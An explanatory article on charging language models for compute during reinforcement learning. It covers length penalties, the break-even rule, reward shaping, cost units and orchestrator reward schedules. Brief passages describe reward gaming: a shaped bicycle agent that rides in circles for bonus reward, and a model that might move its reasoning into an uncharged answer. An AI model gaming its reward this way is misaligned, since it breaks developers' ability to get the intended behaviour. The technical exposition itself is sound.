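# Charging language-model systems for compute during reinforcement learning: cost measures, trade-off weights and discount factors

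## What a compute penalty does to the training objective

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a program or a judge scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely. For a task with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics problem, the score is often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A compute penalty lowers that score by an amount that depends on how much computation the attempt used. Developers can measure computation in tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) or in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which count arithmetic work. A penalty on the number of tokens generated is called a length penalty.

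Length penalties for reasoning models date from early 2025. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 had shown that models do much better at mathematics and programming when they reason at length before answering. But these models also reasoned at length about trivial questions, which researchers call overthinking. Zhu and Li (2025) survey the responses in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*. Two early ones that use reinforcement learning are Arora and Zanette's *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (February 2025), which penalises a correct answer for being long relative to other correct answers to the same question, and Aggarwal and Welleck's *L1* (March 2025), which trains a model to control how long it thinks. By June 2025, *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, which cites both, had proposed another variant. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional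 Step Credit* (October 2026) builds on Arora and Zanette's reward.

### Policies, rollouts and returns

The policy is the trained component that chooses what happens next. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final answer. At the end of the rollout comes the terminal reward, r, which is 0 or 1 where the answer is simply right or wrong and a number between 0 and 1 where a judge grades quality. Along the way each step t incurs a step cost, C_t, the compute charged to that step. The trade-off weight λ converts cost into reward. (Papers also write it α or β.) The discount factor γ is a number of at most 1 by which reward shrinks for each step of delay. The return is the total that training tries to maximise, and with γ = 1, so that delay in itself costs nothing, it is

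return = r − λ · (C_1 + C_2 + … + C_T)

where T is the number of steps in the rollout.

Suppose a model can answer a mathematics question at once, in 50 tokens, or reason further and answer after 2,000. The policy is the language model, each step is one token, and the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. The rollout ends when the model emits its end-of-text token. Because the policy writes the tokens that the penalty counts, training can shorten the reasoning directly.

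An orchestrator is another kind of policy, one that decides which model or tool acts next and when to stop, while other models do most of the writing. In *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration*, Dang, Qian and colleagues (2025) built one that picks a single agent at each step based on the updated state of the task, for up to four steps by default. They subtract λ times a step cost at every step, and the cost grows logarithmically with the step number. In *E³-Orch*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) train an orchestrator that sets an intermediate goal, splits it into subtasks and hands those to "executors", some of which run in parallel. They update only the orchestrator and treat the frozen executors as part of the environment. Liu and colleagues cite Anthropic's Claude Code agent teams and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 Agent Swarm as signs that orchestration has reached deployed systems,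 but say that existing orchestration policies still rely largely on hand-written logic and prompts.

The formula for the return is the same for an orchestrator and a single reasoning model, but a compute penalty can act on different things in each. An orchestrator makes a handful of decisions, each of which may cause an agent with frozen weights to generate thousands of tokens. It can reduce compute by calling fewer agents, choosing agents that use less compute, or stopping sooner, but it cannot train an agent to generate shorter outputs. A single reasoning model makes thousands of small decisions, each of which uses little compute.

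### How rewards become updates

The oldest of the relevant algorithms is REINFORCE, from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. It adjusts a network's weights along the gradient of expected reward, and it estimates that gradient from samples. Dang and colleagues use it for their orchestrator in this form:

gradient ≈ (1/N) · Σ over N rollouts of [ Σ over steps of ∇ log π(a_t | S_t) ] · R

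The term π(a_t | S_t) is the probability that the policy gave to its choice, a_t, in the situation S_t. The inner sum is the direction in which to move the weights to make every choice in that rollout more probable. The rollout's total reward, R, sets how far to move, and a negative R reverses the direction. Because the same R multiplies the whole sum, a wasteful step and a useful one in the same rollout are scaled by the same amount. The algorithm distinguishes them only over many rollouts, because the wasteful step also appears in rollouts with lower reward.

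A raw score is a noisy multiplier, and most methods subtract a baseline from it first: how well the policy usually does on this prompt. The result is the advantage, which measures how much better a rollout did than expected. A common way to get the baseline is to train a second network, the critic, to predict it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* in 2024, does without one. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the practical reason, which is that the critic is typically as large as the policy itself. GRPO samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and scores each against the others. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, write the advantage of rollout i as

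A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model answers a question four times and gets it right twice. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. The correct rollouts get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1, so the update makes the tokens in the correct rollouts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely.

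Length does not enter this calculation. If one of the correct rollouts took 50 tokens and the other 2,000, both get +1. Lee and colleagues use the same two token counts to describe how a correctness-only reward gives a model no signal to be concise. When all four rollouts are correct, as on a question the model has mastered, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The rewards then contribute no gradient, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, so correctness-only GRPO does nothing to shorten a 2,000-token answer.

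Subtracting a compute penalty breaks the tie in favor of the shorter answer. At 0.1 per thousand tokens, the 50-token answer scores 0.995 and the 2,000-token answer scores 0.8. Dividing by the standard deviation then rescales this gap, which can greatly magnify the effect of a small penalty.

### The objective and the break-even rule

The basic objective with a compute penalty is

J = (expected terminal reward) − λ · (expected total cost)

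where both expectations run over the tasks in the training set and the rollouts that the policy produces. With λ = 0 this is the correctness-only objective. As λ grows, accuracy has to justify what it costs.

The exchange rate follows from comparing two courses of action at some point in a rollout. Suppose the policy has already spent K. If it stops and answers, its expected terminal reward is p. If it carries on, it will spend a further ΔC on average, and its expected terminal reward will be p′. With γ = 1 the expected returns are

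stopping: p − λK

continuing: p′ − λ(K + ΔC)

The money already spent, λK, is in both lines and cancels. Continuing is better exactly when

p′ − p > λ · ΔC

The right-hand side is the break-even gain, the smallest rise in expected terminal reward that offsets the penalty for extra compute. At λ = 0.1 per thousand tokens, each additional thousand tokens must raise the success rate by at least ten percentage points to offset the penalty.

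Now give the model two questions, one easy and one hard, with the same two options on each.

| Question | Choice | Chance of a correct answer | Charge (λ = 0.1 per 1,000 tokens) | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Answer at once, 50 tokens | 0.90 | 0.005 | 0.895 |
| Easy | Reason further, 2,000 tokens | 0.95 | 0.200 | 0.750 |
| Hard | Answer at once, 50 tokens | 0.30 | 0.005 | 0.295 |
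| Hard | Reason further, 2,000 tokens | 0.70 | 0.200 | 0.500 |

Reasoning takes 1,950 extra tokens, so the break-even gain is 0.195. Reasoning gains 0.05 on the easy question and 0.40 on the hard one, so the best policy answers the easy question at once and reasons about the hard one. The same policy is best for any λ between about 0.026 and 0.205 per thousand tokens. Below that range, the best policy reasons about both questions, and above it, about neither.

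The model can be selective only if it can tell the two kinds of question apart. If it cannot, and the two kinds are equally common, the average gain from reasoning is 0.225, which still exceeds 0.195, so the model reasons about every question. Its average return is then 0.625, compared with 0.698 for a model that can distinguish them. Some of the benefit of a compute penalty therefore comes from the policy's ability to judge difficulty, which no choice of λ can provide.

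The rule is easy to misapply to a single step, because p′ has to be the expected reward after the best continuation, including later steps that the present one makes possible. Suppose that on the hard question the first 1,000 tokens set up the equations and raise the chance of success only from 0.30 to 0.32, while the remaining 950 solve them and raise it to 0.70. Taken alone, the set-up gains 0.02 for a penalty of 0.10 and looks wasteful, but the whole continuation gains 0.40 for a penalty of 0.195. The return accounts for this because the terminal reward arrives after all the steps, but a training method that grades each step by its immediate effect may not.

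The rule also limits how many tokens are worth using. Terminal reward cannot exceed 1, so at λ = 0.1 per thousand tokens, a response that uses more than 10,000 tokens cannot earn a positive return, however good the answer. *SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, trained with plain GRPO, averaged 13,541 tokens per problem on AIME 2024, a demanding American school mathematics competition, at 71.3% accuracy. With this penalty, its expected return would be about −0.64. A blank answer would always be wrong but would use almost no tokens, so its return would be near zero. A weight that produces sensible behaviour on 2,000-token problems would thus favour giving up on the competition problems.

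The training algorithm doesn't compute p and p′, but works from sampled rollouts. Each rollout's token count is known exactly, while the gain in accuracy has to be estimated by averaging over many rollouts. With sixteen rollouts of each kind on the easy question, the estimate of the 0.05 gain has a standard error of about 0.09. These errors should average out over a whole training run, but in any one update the compute penalty is a much clearer signal than the gain in accuracy.

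### Why a step cost is not reward shaping

Researchers often describe a length penalty as reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards during training. In reinforcement learning theory, shaping is meant to make a task easier to learn. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as training the learner on the task reward plus an extra term while still evaluating it on the original task. The main question is then whether the policy that is best with the extra term is also best without it.

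Adding a term to the reward can change which behaviour is optimal. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a bicycle that moves along a short chain of positions. Each move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal. A forward move is now worth +2 and a backward move is still worth −1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and it can collect more reward by doing this indefinitely than by reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm found the same problem in 1998, in a simulation that rewarded progress towards a goal and did not penalise moving away from it. Their simulated cyclist rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

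The remedy comes from the paper behind those slides, by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Assign to every state a number Φ, its potential, and let the bonus for moving from one state to the next be

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

Bonuses of this form leave the best policies exactly as they were. For the bicycle, a potential that rises by 3 with each position still gives +3 for a forward move but takes 3 away for a backward one, and the round trip earns nothing extra. The general proof rests on cancellation. When the discounted bonuses along a rollout of N steps add up, each intermediate potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is

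γ^N · Φ(final state) − Φ(first state)

The potential of the first state is the same whatever the policy does next, so it cannot affect which course of action scores highest, but the potential of the final state can. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. For any γ above 10/99, the shaped reward is higher for the ending with a reward of 0. The paper's solution is to set Φ to zero wherever a rollout stops. The total bonus is then −Φ(first state) for every rollout from the same prompt, so it doesn't change their ranking.

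A charge per token fails this test. In the running case, the charges total 0.005 for the short answer and 0.2 for the long one. Both rollouts start from the same prompt, so a potential-based bonus would give them the same total for any choice of Φ.

A length penalty is easy to mistake for a potential-based bonus because the penalty on each token looks like a difference of potentials. Let Φ be −λ times the number of tokens written so far, with γ = 1. Then Φ(next state) − Φ(state) is −λ for every token, which is the length penalty. But Φ must be zero at the end of the rollout, so at the final token it would jump from about −0.2 to 0, cancelling all the earlier penalties. A length penalty lacks this final correction, so it lowers the return of long answers relative to short ones.

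A per-token charge changes the training objective even when it is discounted. *Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers a charge of 1 − γ on every token, which adds up to a discounted total of 1 − γ^L for an answer of L tokens. With γ = 0.999, the total is about 0.05 for 50 tokens and 0.86 for 2,000, so it still depends on length. Combining such a charge with the task reward, the paper says, "is an objective change, not merely a variance-reduction device". The paper also proposes using the same information for true shaping, which does not change which policy is best. A separate network would predict how much of the answer is left to write, and its prediction would serve as the potential, held fixed during training and set to zero at the end of the answer. The model would then get quick feedback on whether a token moves it closer to finishing. Zhang and colleagues did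 not train a policy with this method.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, conversely, a bonus on transitions that is not potential-based can make the wrong policy optimal in some task. Bahrpeyma stresses that this result holds when one assumes nothing further about the task. It does not imply that every length penalty changes the best policy in every task. At λ = 0.02 per thousand tokens, the break-even gain in the running case is 0.039. The gains on both questions exceed this, so the most accurate choices remain the best ones. Even a very small penalty breaks ties, however. When two ways of answering are equally accurate, a correctness-only objective scores them equally, but any positive λ gives a higher score to the one that uses fewer tokens.

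Whether a change of goal is a fault depends on what the developer wants. In one of the test problems on Klassen's slides, an agent must cross a grid and its only reward is −1 per step, because the whole task is to get across quickly. Ai and colleagues depart from policy invariance on purpose. They use potential-based shaping, with the chance of reaching a correct answer as the potential, but replace the constant γ with a factor that shrinks as a stretch of reasoning gets longer. They acknowledge that in theory this alters the original policy, but argue that the original objective should not be preserved because it ignores how much computation is used. Compared with plain GRPO, they report an average accuracy gain of 3% with 30% fewer tokens across three models and five mathematics benchmarks. Plain GRPO also lacks the segment-by-segment feedback that their method adds, so the comparison does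 not show how much of the accuracy gain comes from the length-dependent factor.

A drop in accuracy after training with a compute penalty does not by itself show that something went wrong. With λ = 0.1 in the running case, the best policy gets 80% of answers right and uses 1,025 tokens on average, while a policy that always reasons gets 82.5% right and uses 2,000. Training that ends at 80% has therefore found the optimum of the developer's objective. If the developer values the lost 2.5 points more than the 975 tokens saved, the remedy is a smaller λ. If training with the same λ ends at 60%, the penalty does not explain the result and there is some other fault.

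## Choosing what to count as cost

In the running case, the charge was 0.1 per thousand tokens. Tokens are a reasonable unit when one model does all the writing, because each token takes roughly the same amount of arithmetic, so a charge per FLOP would be the same charge with a different λ. When an orchestrator calls models of different sizes, the unit can determine which model it learns to favour.

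Suppose an orchestrator can send a question to a model with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), which answers in 500 tokens, or to one with 8 billion, which takes 5,000. Counted in tokens, the large model is ten times cheaper. The standard estimate of the arithmetic is

FLOPs ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens generated

because the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition per token. The large model's answer takes about 4.05 × 10^14 FLOPs and the small model's about 8 × 10^13. Counted in FLOPs, the large model is about five times dearer.

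At 0.1 per thousand tokens, the charge is 0.05 for the large model's answer and 0.5 for the small model's. For the small model, this rate is equivalent to 0.1 per 1.6 × 10^13 FLOPs. At that FLOP rate, the charge for the large model's answer rises to 2.53, which is more than the maximum reward for a correct answer.

### What the FLOPs estimate leaves out

The estimate goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Their full formula has a second term for attention, the operation that relates each token to the ones before it. They left it out of their totals because their contexts were short, mostly 1,024 tokens. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) gives the attention term for a new token with ℓ tokens before it as 4 × layers × width × ℓ, where width is the length of the vector that represents each token. This is double Kaplan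 and colleagues' figure, and *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) notes that two other papers also use the doubled figure.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes two models of the sizes in the example, an 8B model with 32 layers of width 4,096 and a 405B model with 126 layers of width 16,384. With Erdil's formula, the attention term exceeds the parameter term at a context of about 30,000 tokens in the small model and 98,000 in the large one. In the example, with a negligible prompt, attention adds 8% to the small model's total compute and 0.3% to the large model's, so the large model uses 4.7 times as much compute as the small one, instead of 5.1 times.

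The estimate also leaves out the prompt. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) gives separate formulas for reading a prompt and for generating text after it, and in both, the parameter term is the same for every token. Reading a token therefore takes about as much arithmetic as writing one, although the model can read many at once. Giving the 405B model a 10,000-token prompt would take 8.1 × 10^15 FLOPs, twenty times as much as its 500-token answer. Orchestrators often pass one agent's output to the next, and if only generated tokens count, the compute used to read these hand-overs is left out, however long they are.

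In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so the estimate should count only those. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters but activates about 104 billion, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Using the total would overstate its arithmetic 27-fold. The model is seven times the size of the 405B model but uses about a quarter of the FLOPs per token.

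A more serious omission is memory traffic. To generate each token, a model rereads the KV cache, which stores results for all the earlier tokens, and the chip may spend longer fetching these results than calculating. In *Kinetics*, Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025) convert the bytes read into the FLOPs the chip could have performed in the same time, and add them to the FLOP count. They find that counting FLOPs alone overrates small models, whose caches are large for their size. For 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-0.6B needs 3.5 GB of cache, although its weights take only 1.2 GB, while Qwen3-32B needs 8 GB of cache.

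Their method reverses the ranking again when applied to the example at 16-bit precision. The small model reads about 1.6 trillion bytes of cache over 5,000 tokens, while the large model reads 65 billion over 500. Nvidia's B200, their reference chip, can perform roughly 280 FLOPs in the time it takes to read one byte. Counting each byte read as 280 FLOPs, the totals are about 5.5 × 10^14 for the small model and 4.2 × 10^14 for the large one. These totals assume a busy server, where each read of the weights is shared across many requests.

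### Waiting time, money and calls

Erdil estimates that time per token grows with the square root of parameter count. If an 8B model generates 400 tokens per second, a 405B model generates about 56, which matched the best providers' speeds in 2024. At these rates, the large model would finish a 500-token answer in 8.9 seconds, while the small one would need 12.5 seconds for a 5,000-token answer.

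When agents run in parallel, waiting time does not add up the way cost does. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (Shi, Zheng and Lou, 2026) defines waiting time as the length of the critical path, the slowest chain of calls in which each needs the output of the one before. The paper compares two methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, that cost nearly the same, about $0.0018 per question. Sampling five solutions and combining them took 10.6 seconds, while GDesigner, whose agents exchange messages, took 32.3 seconds.

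A time penalty should fall mainly on the calls that hold up the answer. Shi and colleagues give each call a share of the penalty equal to the length of the longest chain of calls through it, divided by the length of the critical path. When they applied the full penalty to every call instead, waiting time rose by about 10% on all four of their benchmarks and accuracy fell by about one point. Measured time also depends on how busy the server is, so the same decision can receive different penalties on different days. Shi and colleagues found that the number of tokens generated along the critical path closely tracks waiting time, so it may be a steadier measure.

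Money is often the only common unit when an orchestrator calls commercial models, whose developers may not publish parameter counts. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) converts input and output tokens to money at published prices and also charges for waiting time. On questions from two benchmarks, its trained 8B orchestrator averaged 9.2 cents and 8.2 minutes, against 30.2 cents and 19.8 minutes for GPT-5 with basic tools, and was more accurate on both benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.1 without tools also took 8.2 minutes but cost 27.4 cents. GPT-5 was not trained on these charges or this set of tools, so the comparison with it does not isolate the effect of the charges.

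Prices include the provider's margin and change over time. They also vary widely between models. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) lists $0.15 per million tokens for GPT-4o-mini and $15 for Claude Opus. Su and colleagues vary the price list during training so that the orchestrator learns to respond to prices instead of memorising which model is cheap.

The simplest measure is the number of calls. *PFedMA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains an orchestrator that consults agents holding private data at different organisations. In each round, the paper subtracts from the reward the number of agents consulted divided by the maximum allowed. Counting calls makes sense when each call carries a fixed burden, such as counting towards a rate limit or sending another request to a data holder. But a call to a 405B model counts the same as a call to an 8B one, so the orchestrator has no reason to prefer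 the smaller model.

| Measure | 405B model, 500 tokens | 8B model, 5,000 tokens | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 500 | 5,000 | One model of fixed size |
| FLOPs (2 × parameters) | 4.05 × 10^14 | 8 × 10^13 | Open models of mixed sizes, short contexts |
| FLOPs plus memory traffic | 4.2 × 10^14 | 5.5 × 10^14 | Long reasoning on the developer's own hardware |
| Waiting time | 8.9 s | 12.5 s | Users waiting for an answer |
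| Money | $0.001 at $2 per million tokens | $0.001 at $0.20 per million tokens | Models bought from providers |
| Calls | 1 | 1 | A fixed burden per call |

The $0.20 is a 2024 price that Erdil cites for Llama 3 8B. The large model is cheaper if its provider charges less than $2.

### Normalising the cost

When costs are measured in raw units, the size of a weight may not show how much it contributes to the penalty. Shi and colleagues set a penalty of 3.0 per dollar and 0.005 per second. Their trained system averages $0.00077 and 11.7 seconds per GSM8K question, so the penalty is about 0.002 for money and 0.06 for time. Time accounts for 96% of the total, even though the weight on money is 600 times larger.

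Dividing each cost by a reference amount avoids this. *OrcaRouter* (2026), a system that picks a model for each request, divides dollars and milliseconds by fixed maximums, caps both results at 1, and weights them 0.4 and 0.3. With a fixed maximum M, the penalty per token is λ/M throughout training, so the break-even rule applies unchanged. The drawback of the cap is that usage beyond the maximum adds no further penalty. The ACOER method uses an adaptive budget instead of a fixed one.

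Another option is to compare each rollout with its own group. Su and colleagues rescale money and time so that the lowest value in a batch scores 1 and the highest scores 0. Liu and colleagues subtract each decision's cost from the average of its alternatives and divide by their standard deviation. Group normalisation adapts to difficulty. A fixed penalty per token can make long problems not worth attempting, whereas the penalty from a cost scaled from 0 to 1 within the group can never exceed λ. But normalisation hides the size of the difference in cost. Liu and colleagues' formula gives +1 and −1 to two alternatives that cost 1,000 and 1,100 tokens, and the same scores to two that cost 1,000 and 11,000.

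A third reference amount is a moving average of recent costs, which adjusts as the policy changes. The table shows what λ = 0.2 means under each normaliser.

| Normaliser | Price of 1,000 extra tokens at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|
| Fixed maximum of 10,000 tokens | 0.02 |
| Fixed maximum of 2,000 tokens | 0.10 |
| Group's range, answers of 50 to 2,000 tokens | 0.10 |
| Group's range, answers of 1,800 to 2,000 tokens | 1.00 |
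| Moving average of 2,000 tokens | 0.10 |
| Moving average of 1,000 tokens | 0.20 |

The penalty for 1,000 extra tokens equals the accuracy gain needed to break even, so the same λ can require a gain of anywhere from 2 to 100 percentage points. In the group with the narrow range, no two answers differ by 1,000 tokens, but a difference of 200 adds a penalty of 0.2. A λ copied from a paper is therefore of little use without its normaliser.

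Dividing token counts by a moving average can also create a feedback loop, in which shorter responses raise the penalty per token and the higher penalty shortens responses further. This can't happen with a fixed maximum, which keeps the penalty per token constant. In the running example, the best policy averages 1,025 tokens, so with λ = 0.2 the penalty is 0.195 per thousand tokens. Reasoning about the hard question stops being worthwhile at 0.205, which the penalty passes if the average drifts below about 975 tokens. The best policy is then to answer every question immediately. As training moves towards that policy, the average falls towards 50 tokens and the penalty rises towards 4 per thousand.

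Shi and colleagues use moving averages more safely, by applying them to the whole reward. They subtract a running mean and divide by a running standard deviation, each of which keeps 95% of its old value at every update. This scales accuracy and cost by the same factor, so their relative weight stays fixed and only the size of the update changes.

### Capacity-weighted tokens in COLLATOR

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLATOR*, combine several of these measures. Their orchestrator writes a plan for each task that sets out which worker agents to create, which of three models runs each one, and whose output each one reads. The cost of a plan is

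C = Σ over workers of [ weight × (input tokens + output tokens) ]

with a weight of 0.5 for a 7B model, 1 for a 14B model and 2 for a 32B model. Weights exactly proportional to size would be 0.5, 1 and 2.29, so C is close to a FLOP count that includes reading the prompt and leaves out attention. A separate penalty on the number of agents, the links between them and the depth of the plan covers calls and, roughly, waiting time.

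Chen and colleagues turn C into a bonus:

bonus = g × (upper bound − C) / (upper bound − lower bound), limited to between 0 and 1

The factor g is 1 for a correct answer and a smaller number, ρ, for a wrong one. Each task has its own two bounds, which stay fixed during reinforcement learning. The penalty per token is constant for correct answers between the bounds and zero outside them. The paper does not give the values of the bounds, so its weight of 1.5 on the bonus cannot be converted into a penalty per token. The weight is large enough that, if a correct answer earns a task reward of 1, a wrong answer that uses few tokens could outscore a correct one that uses many for any ρ above two-thirds.

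COLLATOR averaged 90.7% over six reasoning and coding benchmarks, against 88.5% for the best alternative, a fixed tree of agents. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it came second, scoring 84.3% against ARG-Designer's 85.3%, but it used about 2,000 weighted tokens per question, compared with ARG-Designer's 3,000. The token comparison somewhat favours COLLATOR, because Chen and colleagues trained it on the same measure they used to rank the methods.

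The choice of worker size accounts for much of the saving. When they assigned the 14B model to every worker, usage on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, doubled from 2,056 to 4,154 weighted tokens and accuracy fell by 1.6 points. They also varied the weight on the bonus:

| Weight on the bonus | Accuracy, % (MMLU / GSM8K / AQuA) | Weighted tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 85.0 / 94.7 / 86.2 | 3,212 / 4,801 / 2,964 |
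| 1.5 | 84.3 / 94.3 / 86.2 | 2,148 / 3,362 / 2,056 |
| 3.0 | 72.2 / 86.2 / 77.6 | 1,645 / 2,455 / 1,444 |

The first doubling saved about a third of the tokens with almost no loss of accuracy. The second saved about another quarter but lowered accuracy by 8 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues chose 1.5 using GSM8K alone, then applied it unchanged to the other benchmarks. The sweep has no run with a weight of zero, so it does not show how many tokens the bonus saves in total.

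### Which tokens to charge

A reasoning model writes its reasoning first and then an answer for the user. Both take the same compute per token, so a developer who wants to reduce total compute has reason to charge for the whole response. The argument for charging only for the reasoning is that users want the answer, and charging for it rewards the model for leaving out explanations or, in a programming task, parts of the program. In one experiment, discounting the whole response slightly reduced accuracy. But if the answer is exempt, the model may move its reasoning there.

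A developer who uses an orchestrator also has to decide whether to count the orchestrator's tokens. COLLATOR's cost covers only the workers. Its orchestrator is a 7B model, with limits of 2,048 tokens for its prompt and 2,048 for its plan. At the 7B weight of 0.5, using both in full would add 2,048 to the cost, about as much as all the workers use on an average AQuA question. Actual plans may be much shorter, but the token charge does little to keep them short.

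The omission can be larger still when the orchestrator is bigger than its agents. Dang and colleagues start their orchestrator from a 70B version of Llama 3.1, and in one set of experiments it directs agents of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They define the step cost as "based on FLOPs or token-level metrics", which leaves open whether the orchestrator's own compute counts. A 70B model uses about 1.4 × 10^14 FLOPs to read 1,000 tokens about the state of a task, as much as an 8B agent uses to write 8,750 tokens. If the step cost covers only the agents, an extra decision that saves a few hundred of their tokens appears to reduce compute, even though it uses more than it saves.

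## Spreading the cost over steps: constant, logarithmic and progress-weighted charges

A developer who has chosen a unit of cost must also decide whether to charge the same amount for it at every point in a rollout. In the running case the charge is constant, at 0.0001 per token from the start of the reasoning to the end.

A constant charge can also be implicit in the reward. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives a reward of 0 at each token position before the first correct solution and 1 at each position from there up to a limit of H tokens. A solution at token h therefore earns H − h + 1, so each token of delay lowers the total by 1. Dividing by H puts the total on the usual scale. With H = 10,000, a correct solution at token 2,000 earns about 0.8, the same as in the running case. But an attempt that never reaches a correct solution earns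 0 however long it runs, so this is a correct-only penalty.

In PFedMA, the orchestrator that consults agents at different organisations, Li and colleagues set the charge for each round against the improvement that the round brings:

step reward = gain in answer quality − risk − (agents consulted / maximum per round)

The formula does not include the round number. In any round, if the maximum is five and the risk term is zero, consulting one agent must raise the quality score by 0.2 for the step reward to break even. The final answer earns a separate reward, so a smaller gain can still be worthwhile.

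### The Puppeteer reward

Dang and colleagues, who call their orchestrator Puppeteer, make later steps dearer. They define the return backwards from the end of the rollout:

at the last step: R_T = r − λ · C_T

at every earlier step: R_t = γ · R_{t+1} − λ · C_t

step cost: C_t = F · log(1 + t/φ)

Here t is the step number, φ is the maximum number of steps, and F is the compute that step t uses. R_1 is the return of the whole rollout, and with γ = 1 it matches the basic formula for the return.

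With a budget of four steps, F = 1 at each step, λ = 0.1, γ = 1 and natural logarithms, the step costs are 0.223, 0.405, 0.560 and 0.693. (Another base would multiply every cost by the same factor, which is equivalent to changing λ.) The costs add up to 1.881, so the total charge is 0.188 and a correct four-step rollout returns 0.812. A correct two-step rollout is charged 0.063 and returns 0.937. An orchestrator that could stop after two steps should therefore continue to four only if the extra steps raise the chance of success by more than 12.5 percentage points. At the paper's own γ of 0.99, a later reward is also discounted slightly more, so the gain has to be slightly larger.

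A constant charge with the same four-step total would be 0.470 per step. The logarithmic schedule charges less than this for the first two steps and more for the last two. Under the constant charge, going from two steps to four is worthwhile if it raises the success rate by more than 9.4 percentage points. If two more agents would raise the success rate from 50% to 61%, the best policy calls them under the constant charge but stops after two steps under the logarithmic one.

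These figures depend on F = 1. The paper's method section bases F on FLOPs or tokens but does not give its scale. If F were a raw token count, an agent that wrote 500 tokens at the first step would incur a charge of 0.1 × 500 × 0.223, or about 11, while the maximum reward for a correct answer is 1. F must therefore be scaled, and without knowing how, nobody can convert the paper's λ of 0.1 into a break-even gain. Dang and colleagues have released their code in the puppeteer branch of the ChatDev repository, and a developer who wants to reuse the reward should check there for the scale before copying the weight.

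The total charge still grows with the step budget, even though t is divided by φ. When F = 1, the step costs over a full budget add up to roughly 0.39φ + 0.35, which is almost proportional to the number of steps allowed. Dang and colleagues raise the limit to 50 steps for ALFWorld, a simulated household in which agents act through text commands. With F = 1 and λ = 0.1, the total charge for a rollout that used all 50 steps would be 1.97, and a rollout of more than 34 steps could not have a positive return even if it succeeded. λ or F therefore has to be smaller when the budget is longer.

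### Which way the logarithm bends

Puppeteer's reward applies a logarithm to the position of each step, and the return adds up the results. The total cost of a rollout therefore grows faster than its number of steps, even though the word "logarithmic" suggests a cost that levels off. Doubling the rollout from two steps to four roughly triples its cost, from 0.629 to 1.881, whereas a constant charge per step would only double it.

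A developer could instead apply a single charge of log(1 + T/φ) to a rollout of T steps, so that each further step adds less than the one before. The table compares the three schedules, with the last one rescaled so that all three give the same total charge for four steps.

| | Logarithm of the step number (Puppeteer) | Constant | Logarithm of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of step 1 | 0.223 | 0.470 | 0.606 |
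| Cost of step 2 | 0.405 | 0.470 | 0.495 |
| Cost of step 3 | 0.560 | 0.470 | 0.418 |
| Cost of step 4 | 0.693 | 0.470 | 0.362 |
| Charge for four steps at λ = 0.1 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Gain needed to go from two steps to four | 12.5 points | 9.4 points | 7.8 points |

The logarithmic length bonus in the ACOER method is a separate construction, so results for one formula do not carry over to the other.

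Puppeteer's schedule also curves only slightly. Since t cannot exceed φ, t/φ runs only from 0 to 1, and over that range log(1 + t/φ) stays within 0.06 of a straight line from zero to the same end point. A developer who charged 0.173 for the first step, twice that for the second and so on would have nearly the same schedule. The logarithm would flatten strongly only at many times the budget, which no rollout can reach.

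Later agents often have more to read, since each one may receive the output of those before it. This can justify a rising charge if F leaves out input tokens, but if F counts them, the rising factor charges for the extra reading a second time. The first few calls usually bring most of the improvement, but a constant charge is enough to discourage later calls that add little, because under the break-even rule a call is worth making only if its improvement outweighs its charge. The case for a rising charge is strongest where the developer wants to discourage long rollouts for a reason that F does not measure, such as the risk that agents keep repeating the same steps.

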